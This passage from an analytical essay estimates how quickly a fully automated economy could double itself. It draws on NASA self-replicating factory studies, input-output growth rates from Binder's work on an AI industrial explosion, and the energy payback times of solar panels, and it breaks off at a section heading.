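Adjusting for labour raises the payback time only slightly. Under full automation, the robots' share of the value added can also be spent on new machines, so the only extra cost is the robots themselves. Suppose half of the $2.67 trillion in value added pays for labour. At $240,000 of work per robot, about 5.5 million robots could do all of that work, and at $100,000 each they would cost $0.55 trillion. This adds a tenth to the capital and raises the payback time from 2.0 years to 2.2.

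The gain from running day and night is probably also smaller than it sounds, because a lot of manufacturing capital is in plants that already run around the clock, such as oil refineries, steelworks and chip plants.

The Bureau's capital totals are net of depreciation, so a machine halfway through its life counts for perhaps half of what it cost. But it may work nearly as well as a new one, and a copy of it costs the full price. If the $5.4 trillion is also a net figure, a new copy of American manufacturing might cost almost twice as much, and the payback time would approach four years.

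The method also treats all manufacturing as interchangeable. Value added includes cheese, paint and medicines, but the factories that make them are of little use for making lathes. The method also counts only manufacturers' own capital, although mines, power stations and railways would have to double as well. Input-output tables can deal with both problems.

Without any gain from AI management, the ratio implies a payback time of two to four years, or a doubling time of about one and a half to three years before wear. Getting down to one year requires most of the two- to fourfold improvement that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI. That improvement is plausible where management is as poor as much of today's, but it is a guess, and it affects the result more than any figure they took from the statistics. Their note also gives differing estimates of the initial doubling time, "on the order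 of a year" in one passage and a few years in another.

### Closure

Dollar figures can't show whether a group of machines is able to make all of its own parts. Engineers who design self-copying factories for space have to face this directly, since a factory on the Moon can't order a ball bearing from a catalogue. They call the property closure. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a ten-week study in the summer of 1980, divides it into three requirements:

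- Matter closure means that the system can handle and shape matter in every way needed to build itself.
- Energy closure means that it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to power the work.
- Information closure means that it can direct and control the whole process.

Full automation meets most of the third requirement. In 1980 the team considered having people on Earth steer the machines by remote control, and capable AI could take over that job. But AI runs on chips, which are among the hardest things for a self-copying factory to make, and better software alone does not improve matter closure.

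It isn't obvious that a set of machines can ever make all its own parts. A lathe needs bearings, the bearings need a grinder, and the grinder has parts of its own. According to the NASA team, the list of parts eventually stops growing if making each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part that isn't already on the list, and otherwise it grows forever. A list that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends at 2,000 if the average is 0.5, and at 10,000 if it is 0.9.

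Vontiesenhausen and Darbro argued in *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA engineering study from the same year, that the list must stop. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, many of them shared, and a smaller number of machines can make them all. Existing industry shows this, because the world's factories together make all the world's factories. The practical question is how small a complete set can be, and the NASA team said that nobody knew.

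The supply of raw materials has to be complete too. The team calculated that a factory of its own design, which needs only 18 chemical elements, would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of useful output. A factory supplying the 84 elements that US industry used in the 1970s would have to process 2,984 kilograms. To produce 100 tons a year, the first factory would have to dig up 4,500 tons of soil a year and the second almost 300,000.

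Nearly all of that digging is for the rarest ingredients. Processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output would supply over 90 percent of the material by weight. The team therefore thought it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", which are light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves had estimated closure of 90 to 96 percent.

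### The lunar factory and its successors

The NASA design starts with a 100-ton "seed" that lands on the Moon and takes a year to unpack. Five paving robots melt the soil into slabs of basalt to make a floor. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site, chemical plants extract the elements, and other machines cast, cut and assemble the parts under a canopy of solar cells. The finished factory is 120 metres across and can make 100 tons of its own components a year.

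The team assumed that the factory would copy itself in a year, although people sometimes cite this as an estimate. The team then estimated how heavy each part of the factory would have to be to achieve it. The total, between 63 and 146 tons, is more informative than the assumed year because it implies that the factory would make its own mass in about 8 to 18 months. The team called its numbers "only crude estimates", and the chemical plants alone could weigh anything from 15 to 76 tons.

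These are working months, and in NASA's growth table a working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night. A factory on Earth with steady power wouldn't have this problem. The low total also leaves out the equipment for making electronics, the hardest part of the job. The table lists three tons of this equipment in brackets, but the low estimate for all fabrication machinery is only 137 kilograms.

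NASA's team also compared two ways of growing. If each factory builds copies on its own, there are 512 factories after ten working years, including the setup year. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, each copy starts helping sooner, and there are more than 12,000. The second figure results from the same compounding that makes a fleet with pooled earnings grow 2.7-fold in one payback time.

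Estimates for single machines are much shorter. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) calculated how long industrial machines take to process their own weight in product. A 25-ton pipe-making machine takes two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. Since a piece of metal passes through about five machines, Shubov estimated 12 to 20 days for the whole shaping process.

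That is evidence that shaping metal needn't limit growth, but it is a poor guide to doubling times, because building another pipe mill would take a great deal besides pipe. The figure also leaves out mining, smelting and the power supply. Other tools are much slower. One 600-kilogram metal printer in Shubov's list produces at most 5 cubic centimetres an hour, so it would need about 21 months to print its own weight in steel.

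Shubov's factory doesn't have closure either. It makes simple parts but imports its most complicated machinery from Earth, and the tonnage imported may rise once exponential growth begins. It also needs astronauts, whose number nearly doubles each time the factory does, reaching tens of thousands after 10 to 12 doublings.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, were more exact about what a small system can't make. They designed a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that would mine asteroids and print copies of its own mechanical parts. It could make frames, brackets, antennas and the mechanical parts of its robot arm and printer, but not computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers or the wiring in its motors. It could make 47 kilograms of its parts and would have to bring 23, so closure is about two-thirds by weight (Borgue and Hein round it to 70 percent).

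They thought that a probe could in theory make everything. But the printers for solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, which is more than the probe itself, and they would need copying too. So the probe carries a stock of electronics for its descendants and stops multiplying when the stock runs out. With ten sets on board, there can be at most ten copies, however fast it prints.

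*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, a 2023 proposal, makes the same compromise.

 The robots in that asteroid design build frames on site and fit them with electronics and actuators from a supply that came with them.

### What a few imported parts do to growth

A system with 95 percent closure still imports 5 percent of its mass, so it can't keep growing faster than its supplier. A 100-ton factory that doubles every year would need 5 tons of imports in the first year and 2,560 tons in the tenth.

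If the supplier can send no more than 100 tons a year, the factory can add at most 2,000 tons of machinery a year. It doubles as planned for five years, reaching 3,200 tons, and then adds 2,000 tons a year. After ten years it weighs 13,200 tons instead of 102,400, and the next doubling will take more than six years. Halving the imported share to 2.5 percent would double the yearly addition but prolong exponential growth by only about a year.

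The supplier might be growing too. If chip output rises 30 percent a year and every robot needs the same number of chips, a robot population that could otherwise double every year will eventually double only every 2.6 years. Designing a robot that needs half as many chips allows one extra doubling, after which the population again grows only as fast as chip output.

Measuring by weight also understates how much a system imports. The computing hardware for Binder's $30,000 robot would cost about another $14,000 on his figures. It might be a small part of the weight, but it is nearly a third of the combined cost.

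On Earth, robots could build the chip plants as well. Chips would then no longer be imported, but the chip plants would also have to double. This may not slow growth much. Suppose ordinary parts make up 95 percent of the value of new machinery and come from factories that produce their own value in one year, while chips make up the other 5 percent and come from plants that take five years. The average payback time is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 years, so making the chips lengthens it by a fifth and removes the ceiling.

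The sum works only if the system is large enough to include a chip plant, because nobody can build a thousandth of one. The NASA team had the same problem with much simpler equipment. The smallest practical version of their acid-leaching plant weighed about a ton, the seed needed two, and several other subsystems could not have been made much smaller without a new design.

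## How fast a whole automated economy could copy itself

Existing industry already makes all of its own parts, so one can avoid the problem of closure by estimating how fast the whole of industry could copy itself, instead of designing a self-copying factory. Governments collect most of the necessary data in input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. For example, a table gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into each dollar of smelted aluminium.

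The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Binder calculated this rate, now called the von Neumann growth rate, for the American economy, assuming that robots and computers replace every worker and that the economy has to build these machines too.

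### From purchases to a growth rate

Without foreign trade, an industry's output has four possible uses. Other producers use some of it up, as a carmaker uses steel. Some replaces worn-out equipment, households consume some, and the rest becomes new equipment and buildings. If households consume nothing, the economy grows fastest when each industry makes just enough for the other three uses. Any extra steel would lie idle until the other industries caught up.

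In symbols, write x for the list of every industry's yearly output. Three tables describe how the industries depend on one another:

- A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- D gives the equipment each industry wears out per dollar of output.
- B gives the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output.

With no consumption, output has to cover the goods used up, the replacements and the new equipment:

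x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt)

When every industry grows at the same rate g, the yearly increase dx/dt equals gx. The equation then becomes

Tx = (1/g)x, where T = (I − A − D)⁻¹B

and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number one. Each entry of T gives the output of one industry needed to expand another by a dollar a year, including what suppliers use up along the way. Dollars divided by dollars per year leave years, so every entry is a time. The entries on the diagonal give each industry's own payback time, meaning how long it takes to make as much of its product as its own expansion requires.

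Multiplying x by T changes the size of every output by the same factor and leaves the proportions alone. Mathematicians call such a factor an eigenvalue. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of T, the von Neumann growth rate is

g = 1/λ

The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that this eigenvalue comes with a mix of outputs in which no industry produces a negative amount. With only one industry, T is a single number, the payback time P, and the formula reduces to g = 1/P.

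### Two industries that need each other

Suppose an economy has only two industries, one making robots and the other machine tools. Expanding either one takes some of both products.

| To expand output by $1 a year | Robots needed | Machine tools needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot industry | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Machine tool industry | $0.50 | $0.10 |

Each industry has an own payback of 0.1 year. If robots needed only robots, their number would grow at a rate of 10 per year and double in 25 days, and the same goes for machine tools. But for this table the largest eigenvalue is

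λ = 0.1 + √(1.00 × 0.50) = 0.81 years

so the growth rate is 1.24 per year, and the two industries together double in about 6.7 months. That is eight times as long as either would take alone.

The delay occurs because the economy needs machine tools to expand robot production and robots to expand the machine tool industry. Growth is fastest when the economy makes $1.41 of machine tools for each dollar of robots.

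Cutting both own paybacks to zero would hardly help, since doubling would still take 5.9 months. Halving the number of robots that the machine tool industry needs would help more, cutting the doubling time to 5.0 months.

This holds for any number of industries. The largest eigenvalue is never smaller than any diagonal entry, so one industry's payback time sets an upper limit on growth. It can't set a lower limit, because the payback calculation assumes that every other industry can already supply what the expansion requires.

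Binder's figures for the United States show how loose the limit can be. Binder assumes that robots do all the work, that factories run around the clock with normal stoppages, and that nobody builds offices or other capital that only human workers need. The figures also leave out construction lags.

| Industry | Own payback (years) | Doubling time if nothing else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 28 days |
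| Electric power | 0.082 | 21 days |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 20 days |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 13 days |
| Computing | 0.028 | 7 days |

The whole economy grows at 1.15 per year and doubles in about seven months. Even the slowest industry in the table, taken alone, could double almost eight times as fast.

So a short payback for one product, whether steel or robots, tells us very little about how fast an economy could grow. A long payback is more informative because it sets a minimum doubling time. If the same economy ran on present-day solar panels, electric power's own payback would be about 1.6 years, and the economy could not double in less than 13 months, even with improvements elsewhere.

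### What Binder found for the United States

In the first part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder uses the American tables for 2017, the most recent with enough detail. They track 402 industries, and he keeps the 398 whose codes match the goods they make. He takes figures for each industry's equipment and buildings from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. He adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry depends on, bringing total capital to $34 trillion. In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing costs to make them more realistic, and the growth rates fell moderately.

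The results depend on how intensively plants run, so Binder calculates four cases. In the first, plants run as they do now. In the second, they run at full capacity during their existing shifts. In the third, "emergency" use, they run day and night, as in a wartime effort, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. In the fourth, everything runs for all 168 hours of the week, which Binder treats as a theoretical maximum. He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two.

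The table gives growth rates per year, with each row adding a cost to the row above.

| Costs included | As now | Full capacity | Emergency | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

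With everything except consumption included, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.59 per year if plants ran as they would in an emergency, and 0.95 per year if they ran nonstop. It would double in 14 months at the first rate and 9 months at the second. If plants kept to today's hours, doubling would take about 18 months. These figures apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the present one doesn't.

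Binder models construction lags by multiplying the new equipment that each industry needs by exp(gL), the same correction that applies to a single fleet of robots. He assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which means a building takes about a year to construct. That is cautious compared with his own estimate that robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months.

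Longer lags slow the whole economy less than they would slow a robot with a six-week payback time, because the economy's payback time is over a year. In the emergency case with robots and computing included, adding an average wait of two years for buildings, but none for equipment, cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 per year and raises the doubling time from 10.5 to 17 months.

Binder assumes that a machine loses the same value each year however hard it works. He estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points in the emergency case and 9 points in the nonstop case. Even the larger drop would only lower the nonstop rate from 1.38 to about 1.29.

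Results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD members, at current rates of use and with only 45 industries each. He excluded Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital figures look wrong. The other 16 range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the United States on this coarser data. He couldn't find reliable figures for China, but told a reader of *The AI industrial explosion* that he would expect somewhat faster growth there because its production uses more labour.

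The free-labour rate at current hours implies a payback time of 1/0.61, or 1.6 years. Dividing American manufacturing's capital by the value it adds gave 2.0 years. Binder's figure is shorter even though it includes mines, power stations and roads, probably because its mix of industries is different. In the fastest-growing economy, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. Both need much less capital per dollar of output than an oil refinery or a chip plant. Food factories and paint makers, which the simple ratio includes, mostly drop out.

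### What happens if robots cost ten times as much

In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent. Almost all the rest is buildings, machinery, metal, vehicles and energy, which the economy would need even if labour were free.

A higher price for robots therefore has a limited effect on how fast the whole economy doubles. A tenfold increase would lengthen a robot's own payback time from six weeks to about 14 months. When Binder makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the whole economy's growth rate in an emergency falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and its doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 18.

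Such an increase lowers the growth rate by more than 40 percent, so Binder understates the effect when he calls it not significant in his later essay. The economy's payback time, which is the reciprocal of its growth rate, is 1.18 years with free labour. Robots and computing at the expected prices add 0.09 years, bringing it to 1.27. At ten times those prices they add 1.0 years, close to ten times as much, bringing it to 2.17. So the cost of replacing labour adds to everything else that has to double. Tripling that cost would raise the doubling time by only about a month and a half, but a tenfold increase would make it nearly as large as all the other costs together.

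Computing could be much more than ten times as expensive. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match a human brain goes up to a hundred times the estimate Binder uses. Data centres account for about a quarter of the combined output of robots and data centres. If they also account for a quarter of the extra 0.09 year, making computing a hundred times as expensive would add over two years to the payback time, and the economy would take about two and a half years to double. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth greatly, but doubts they would stay so high for long.

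Some readers thought that chip production would be the bottleneck even at the expected prices. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. He added that he might be missing a problem hidden inside a larger industry in the tables. He may be, because the tables combine many kinds of machines, which can hide a bottleneck in one of them.

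### Production methods for an economy without workers

All these figures assume that robots take over today's jobs and change nothing else. Factories would still pay for offices, canteens and payroll systems, and would still use methods that managers chose when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In the third part of the series, Binder works out how much faster an automated economy could grow with methods better suited to it, using only technology that exists now or has existed before.

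He starts from an emergency growth rate of 0.68 per year, with a separate construction lag for each industry and the fastest building times achieved. The rate excludes the extra cost of mining and energy. He then makes four changes.

The best-supported change is to drop everything that exists only for human workers. Offices provide the largest saving, followed by management and administrative services. Vehicles and other mobile machines get a little cheaper without cabs and seats. This change alone raises the growth rate to 0.88 per year and cuts the doubling time from 12 months to nine and a half.

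AI could also run the average factory as well as the best ones are run. The top tenth of American plants produce at least 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant, but Binder counts only a third of the spread between good and bad plants as fixable through better management, research, software and skills. The gain is modest, partly because some of it is a saving in labour, which is already cheap.

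The other two changes are more speculative. If the economy doubled every year, it would be a billion times larger after 30 years, so cheaper machines that wear out sooner would be a better investment than machines built to last that long. Where robots are cheap, factories could use more of them and less specialised equipment. Binder calculates that robots and computing would replace a worker at about 8 percent of the present wage.

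With all four changes, the growth rate is 1.28 to 1.41 per year, and the economy doubles in about six months. But the upper figure depends on how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and the AI model Claude estimated those limits without measurements. The estimated gain from using more labour is based on studies of how firms respond to small changes in wages, and nobody has observed how they respond when labour becomes 92 percent cheaper.

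Binder's second line of evidence depends less on such guesses. Using US input-output tables, which go back to 1947, he calculates that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since then. For seventy years, manufacturers have replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each dollar of output. If labour is cheap, an old steel mill with many workers and less machinery becomes the better design.

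So his model uses the best method for each good from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. He can do this for only 97 of the 398 industries, because most goods, unlike steel or electricity, have changed too much to compare across years. Using only the goods he can compare most reliably, and dropping the offices, he gets a growth rate of 1.12 and a doubling time of a little over seven months. With all 97 industries, better management and short-lived equipment, the rate is 1.69 to 1.84, or a doubling every four and a half to five months.

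Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The slow end seems much better supported than the fast end. Removing the offices and borrowing a few well-understood old methods would be enough to bring the doubling time to about seven months, but reaching four months would require most of the speculative changes to work as well as he hopes.

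### How far to trust the data

The tables record dollars rather than physical quantities such as kilowatt-hours or tons of steel. Binder replies that with this many industries the entries follow the physical quantities closely. A stronger reply is that, mathematically, a uniform change in the price of one good doesn't affect the growth rate.

If machine tools become half as expensive in the two-industry example, expanding robot output by a dollar a year takes $0.50 of tools. But a dollar of machine tool output now means twice as many tools, so expanding it by a dollar a year takes $1.00 of robots instead of $0.50. The product of the two numbers is still 0.5, and the economy still doubles in 6.7 months. Likewise, if a monopolist doubled the price of steel for everyone, many entries in the American tables would change, but the growth rate would stay the same.

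Errors that don't cancel are more of a concern. An industry may sell several different products, such as ordinary steel beams and special alloys for turbines. The model treats a dollar of one as interchangeable with a dollar of the other, so it may not show a shortage of the alloys.

Using 398 industries helps with this, but less than one might expect. The Bureau reports capital for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gives every industry in a group the same capital per dollar of output. The data are therefore coarsest for capital, which matters most. But cruder data don't seem to change the answer much. When he merged the industries into 71 for the second part of *The AI industrial explosion*, the emergency growth rate with robots and computing fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

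A larger problem is that the capital figures, like those for manufacturing alone, are net of depreciation and so understate what new copies would cost. Binder does not adjust for this. If new copies of all American capital would cost twice the recorded value, the emergency doubling time would rise from 14 months to a little over two years. The true correction is probably smaller, because some old equipment produces less and some of the recorded loss in value reflects newer models that do more, but it would still be larger than the effect of construction lags.

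Assuming fixed recipes could make the growth estimate too low or too high. Binder considers the assumption conservative because a robot economy could choose better methods, and his own results with old methods support him. But the model also assumes that the recipes would still work at many times the present scale. It treats the United States as a closed economy, so domestic industries, with American costs, have to supply the equipment that American factories now import. An average for the nearest domestic industry may be a poor guide to machines that no American company makes, such as the most advanced chipmaking tools.

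### How much people consume

People would consume part of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment rather than reinvest it all, and the growth rate would fall roughly in proportion to the share they consume. The table applies this to the two adjusted rates, 0.59 and 0.95. It slightly overstates the longer doubling times, because waiting for a factory to be built reduces growth less when growth is slow.

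| Share reinvested | Doubling time, emergency | Doubling time, nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 months | 9 months |
| 70% | 20 months | 13 months |
| 50% | 28 months | 18 months |
| 30% | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 5.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 5% | 23 years | 15 years |

Binder's figure of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output falls between the two columns. It corresponds to a maximum rate of about 0.83 per year.

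The share of output that is reinvested affects the doubling time more than any other input. An economy that consumed 95 percent of its net output would take decades to double, even with robots doing all the work and factories running day and night. Full automation removes the shortage of workers that makes extra factories pointless today, but the owners wouldn't necessarily want to save most of their income.

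Economists usually approach this with a model by Frank Ramsey, in which people choose between consuming now and consuming more later. The best growth rate is then

(r − ρ)/η

where r is the return on investment, here the von Neumann growth rate, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future. The last term, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is small, people reinvest a share of about 1/η. Binder cites estimates of η from 1 to 2, which imply reinvesting between half and nearly all of net output, and a survey of more than 200 economists with an average answer of 1.35. His illustration, the bottom row of the earlier table of growth rates, gives doubling times of 2.2 years in an emergency and 1.2 years nonstop.

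It is hard to put much weight on this, because the savings that economists have observed were chosen when returns were a few percent a year, far below 59 percent. Binder admits that ρ could also be large if people feared a catastrophe. Elsewhere in the series, he doubts that the Ramsey model is the right way to think about saving in such an economy.

Binder's better argument is that competition would push firms and governments to reinvest. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years. Firms that want market share and governments that want military power would therefore have reason to reinvest heavily. Binder also expects demand to last through more than three doublings, since giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy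 American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

One skeptical reader of *The AI industrial explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that the owners of the machines might get into an arms race, or try to remake the world to suit their religion or ideology, and that neither project has a natural limit. The first reader called these very specific scenarios rather than a normal extension of economics, which seems fair. An arms race is plausible, but the input-output tables contain no evidence about whether one would happen.

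Vasco Grilo made a broader version of this criticism when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder. Grilo wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder would probably accept part of this, since the von Neumann rate is by definition a maximum. But he thinks stopping the growth altogether would be very difficult, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them.

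### Tasks that only people can do

In a model with fixed recipes, one input can't substitute for another, so the steady growth rate is zero if even one task requires human workers whose number can't grow. Suppose that every new machine needed an hour of inspection by a human expert and the number of experts was fixed. Output could rise until the experts had no hours left, but then it would stop growing, however quickly steel mills and robots paid for themselves.

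Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks. If humans still do one task in twenty, this allows a little over four doublings. If they do one in a hundred, the economy could grow a hundredfold, but that is only 2.3 more doublings, or less than three years at 14 months each. Partial automation can therefore give a few years of very fast growth, but continuing beyond that would require automating the hardest tasks as well.

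Most American productivity growth has come from moving tasks from people to machines, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The paper studies total factor productivity, which grows when output rises by more than increases in labour and capital explain. In its model, production is a chain of tasks, and the weakest ones limit total output. Automating more tasks mattered so much because machines improved quickly while people hardly improved at any given task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the same pace, productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. They call their numbers very preliminary.

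Jones and Tonetti's result doesn't contradict Binder's growth rates, which depend on having more machines, not better ones. Once machines do every task in making machines, human labor can no longer be the weak link. But the result does undermine the idea that an economy could get most of the way to those rates by automating most of the work. It also fits with Binder's claim that slow growth forecasts are really forecasts of incomplete automation. The disagreement is mainly about how long the last tasks would take to automate, and Binder offers little evidence on that beyond expecting that several years of rapid growth would be long enough.

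### Whether doubling everything doubles output

The von Neumann calculation assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the factories and robots doubles output. This is almost obvious for one factory, since a copy on a similar site should perform as well as the original. Economists who doubt that it holds for a whole economy usually point to an input that nobody can copy.

Labour has traditionally been the main example of an input that an economy can't manufacture, which is why standard theory requires a steady supply of new ideas for long-run growth. Binder replies that this conclusion applies only to an economy that can't manufacture its workers, and that one that can will grow by adding more of them, without new ideas. This is a good answer for labour. He also argues that minerals are plentiful enough for an economy far larger than today's, but he has no comparable reply about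 land or the difficulty of coordinating an economy that keeps doubling.

A fixed input such as land would slow growth less if producers could easily economise on it. Suppose that land earns 5 percent of income and that output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, making it proportional to K^0.95, where K is the stock of machines and buildings. Ten times as much capital would then reduce output per unit of capital by 11 percent, and the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.53 a year. A thousand times as much, or about ten doublings, would reduce output per unit of capital by 29 percent and the growth rate to 0.42, at which the economy would still double every 20 months. If producers couldn't economise on land at all, growth would continue at full speed until they had used every suitable site, and then stop.

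## How soon an energy system returns the energy spent on it

In Binder's tables for the United States, the energy industries take longer to pay for their own expansion than any others, and building the grid from solar panels makes the gap much wider. Engineers can check this without using prices by calculating a power source's energy payback time, which is how long the source takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it.

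Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build from raw materials and delivers 10 MJ a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. A fleet of N panels delivers 10N MJ a day, and if all of that goes into making panels, the fleet adds N/10 panels a day. It grows at 0.1 per day and doubles in about seven days. This is the formula g = 1/P again, with energy in place of money.

The fleet can't grow faster than this, however cheap robots and factories become. It would actually grow more slowly, because everything else needs power too. If panel-making got a fifth of the electricity, the fleet would take 35 days to double. The rest of the economy could grow faster than its panels for a while by using power more efficiently or burning gas, but an economy that runs only on panels can't keep doing so.

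### Energy, money and lifetime returns

A panel's financial payback time depends on the local price of electricity and on the panel's own price, which covers wages, profit and interest as well as energy. Its energy payback time doesn't depend on either price. If the price of electricity doubled, the panel would earn back its cost in about half the time but take just as long to return the energy spent on it.

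*Strategic timing for the decarbonization contributions by China's photovoltaic manufacturers* calculates separate payback times for energy, money and carbon emissions. These times can differ widely. In *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems*, a study of American solar farms by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the standard system returns the energy spent on it in 0.6 years but takes 2.1 years to make up for its carbon emissions. Carbon payback ranges from 0.8 to 20 years, depending on the supply chain and the site.

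People also confuse energy payback with energy return on investment, which is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy invested in it. A source supplies net energy only if this ratio exceeds one, according to *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS). The ratio depends on how long the source lasts. According to *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026), a payback time of about a year gives a ratio of roughly 20 for a system that lasts 20 years and about 30 for one that lasts 30.

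Those extra ten years barely help a fleet that doubles every few months, because hardly any of its panels are old enough to benefit. A sturdy panel that returns the energy spent on it in one year and lasts 30 years returns 30 times that energy over its life. A flimsy panel that takes five weeks and lasts one year returns only about 10 times the energy spent on it, yet a fleet of flimsy panels could grow ten times as fast.

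### Measured values for solar

Energy payback times come from life-cycle assessments, which follow a product from mining to disposal. The standard formula, in IEA PVPS's *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment of Photovoltaic* (2020), adds up the energy needed to produce the materials and to make, transport, install and dispose of the system. It then divides that total by the system's net yearly output, which is the energy it produces in a year minus the energy used for upkeep.

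*Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) puts the energy payback time of rooftop systems in Europe at 1.0 year for the usual single-crystal silicon panels and 0.8 years for cadmium telluride, a thin-film alternative. NREL estimates 0.5 to 1.2 years for American solar farms, with Phoenix as the sunniest case and Seattle as the least sunny. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives about one year, depending on location, and attributes the improvement in payback time to manufacturers using less silicon per watt.

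With a payback time of one year, a fleet of solar panels could double in a little over eight months if all its output went into making new panels. The solar market has been growing by about 27 percent a year, according to Philipps and Warmuth, so it doubles roughly every three years. Energy payback therefore isn't what limits the industry's growth today.

These values are too low for an economy that runs on solar power alone, because they leave out storage. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* points out that standard assessments exclude batteries, backup plants and grid balancing. That makes sense for a rooftop panel on a grid with plenty of gas plants, but a solar-powered smelter would need stored electricity at night. According to *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (2026), most assessments also leave out inverters, wiring, transport and disposal,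 though Stucki and colleagues include an inverter that needs replacing after 15 years.

### Counting output as electricity or as primary energy

All the figures above depend on how analysts convert electricity into primary energy, which can change the payback time more than threefold. Life-cycle analysts measure the energy invested as primary energy, meaning the energy in coal, gas, uranium and other sources before conversion. A panel delivers electricity, and a power station uses roughly three units of fuel energy to make one unit of electricity. Analysts usually credit the panel with the fuel that the grid would have used to produce the same electricity.

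Suppose making a panel takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of primary energy, and the panel delivers 1,000 kWh of electricity a year. If each kWh of electricity counts as 1 kWh of primary energy, payback takes three years. On a grid that uses 3 kWh of fuel to generate each kWh of electricity, the panel's annual output counts as 3,000 kWh of primary energy, and payback takes one year.

The one-year figures use this credit. Stucki and colleagues also report that their silicon system uses 0.44 MJ of fossil fuels for each kWh it delivers over 30 years. A kWh is 3.6 MJ, so the fuel energy equals 12 percent of lifetime output, or about 3.7 years of electricity. The rooftop system's payback time is therefore 1.0 or 3.7 years, depending on how one counts its output.

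The credit also depends on the grid. As a grid gets more of its power from wind and sun, it uses less fuel per kWh, so each panel gets less credit and its payback time rises even if the panel is unchanged. Cleaner power also lowers the primary energy needed to make new panels, which partly offsets this rise.

For an economy that runs on panels, the payback time depends on what kind of energy the factories need. If the 3,000 kWh in the example was fuel that power stations burned to give the panel factory 1,000 kWh of electricity, the payback time is one year, because a panel can supply that much electricity in a year. If the factory burned the fuel directly for heat, and electric furnaces would need just as much heat, the payback time is three years. Real factories use both electricity and heat. Purifying a kilogram of silicon takes 52 kWh of electricity and 12 kWh of heat, according to the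 figures Stucki and colleagues use, so that step is close to the first case. For the whole rooftop system, the payback time is between 1.0 and 3.7 years.

Binder prefers to count output as electricity. He uses input-output tables rather than a life-cycle study to estimate a payback time of 1.6 years for present-day American solar farms, which falls within that range. When he models the whole automated economy as running on such farms, its growth rate drops from 1.15 to 0.48 per year, and its doubling time rises from about seven months to about 17.

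### The argument over a solar speed limit

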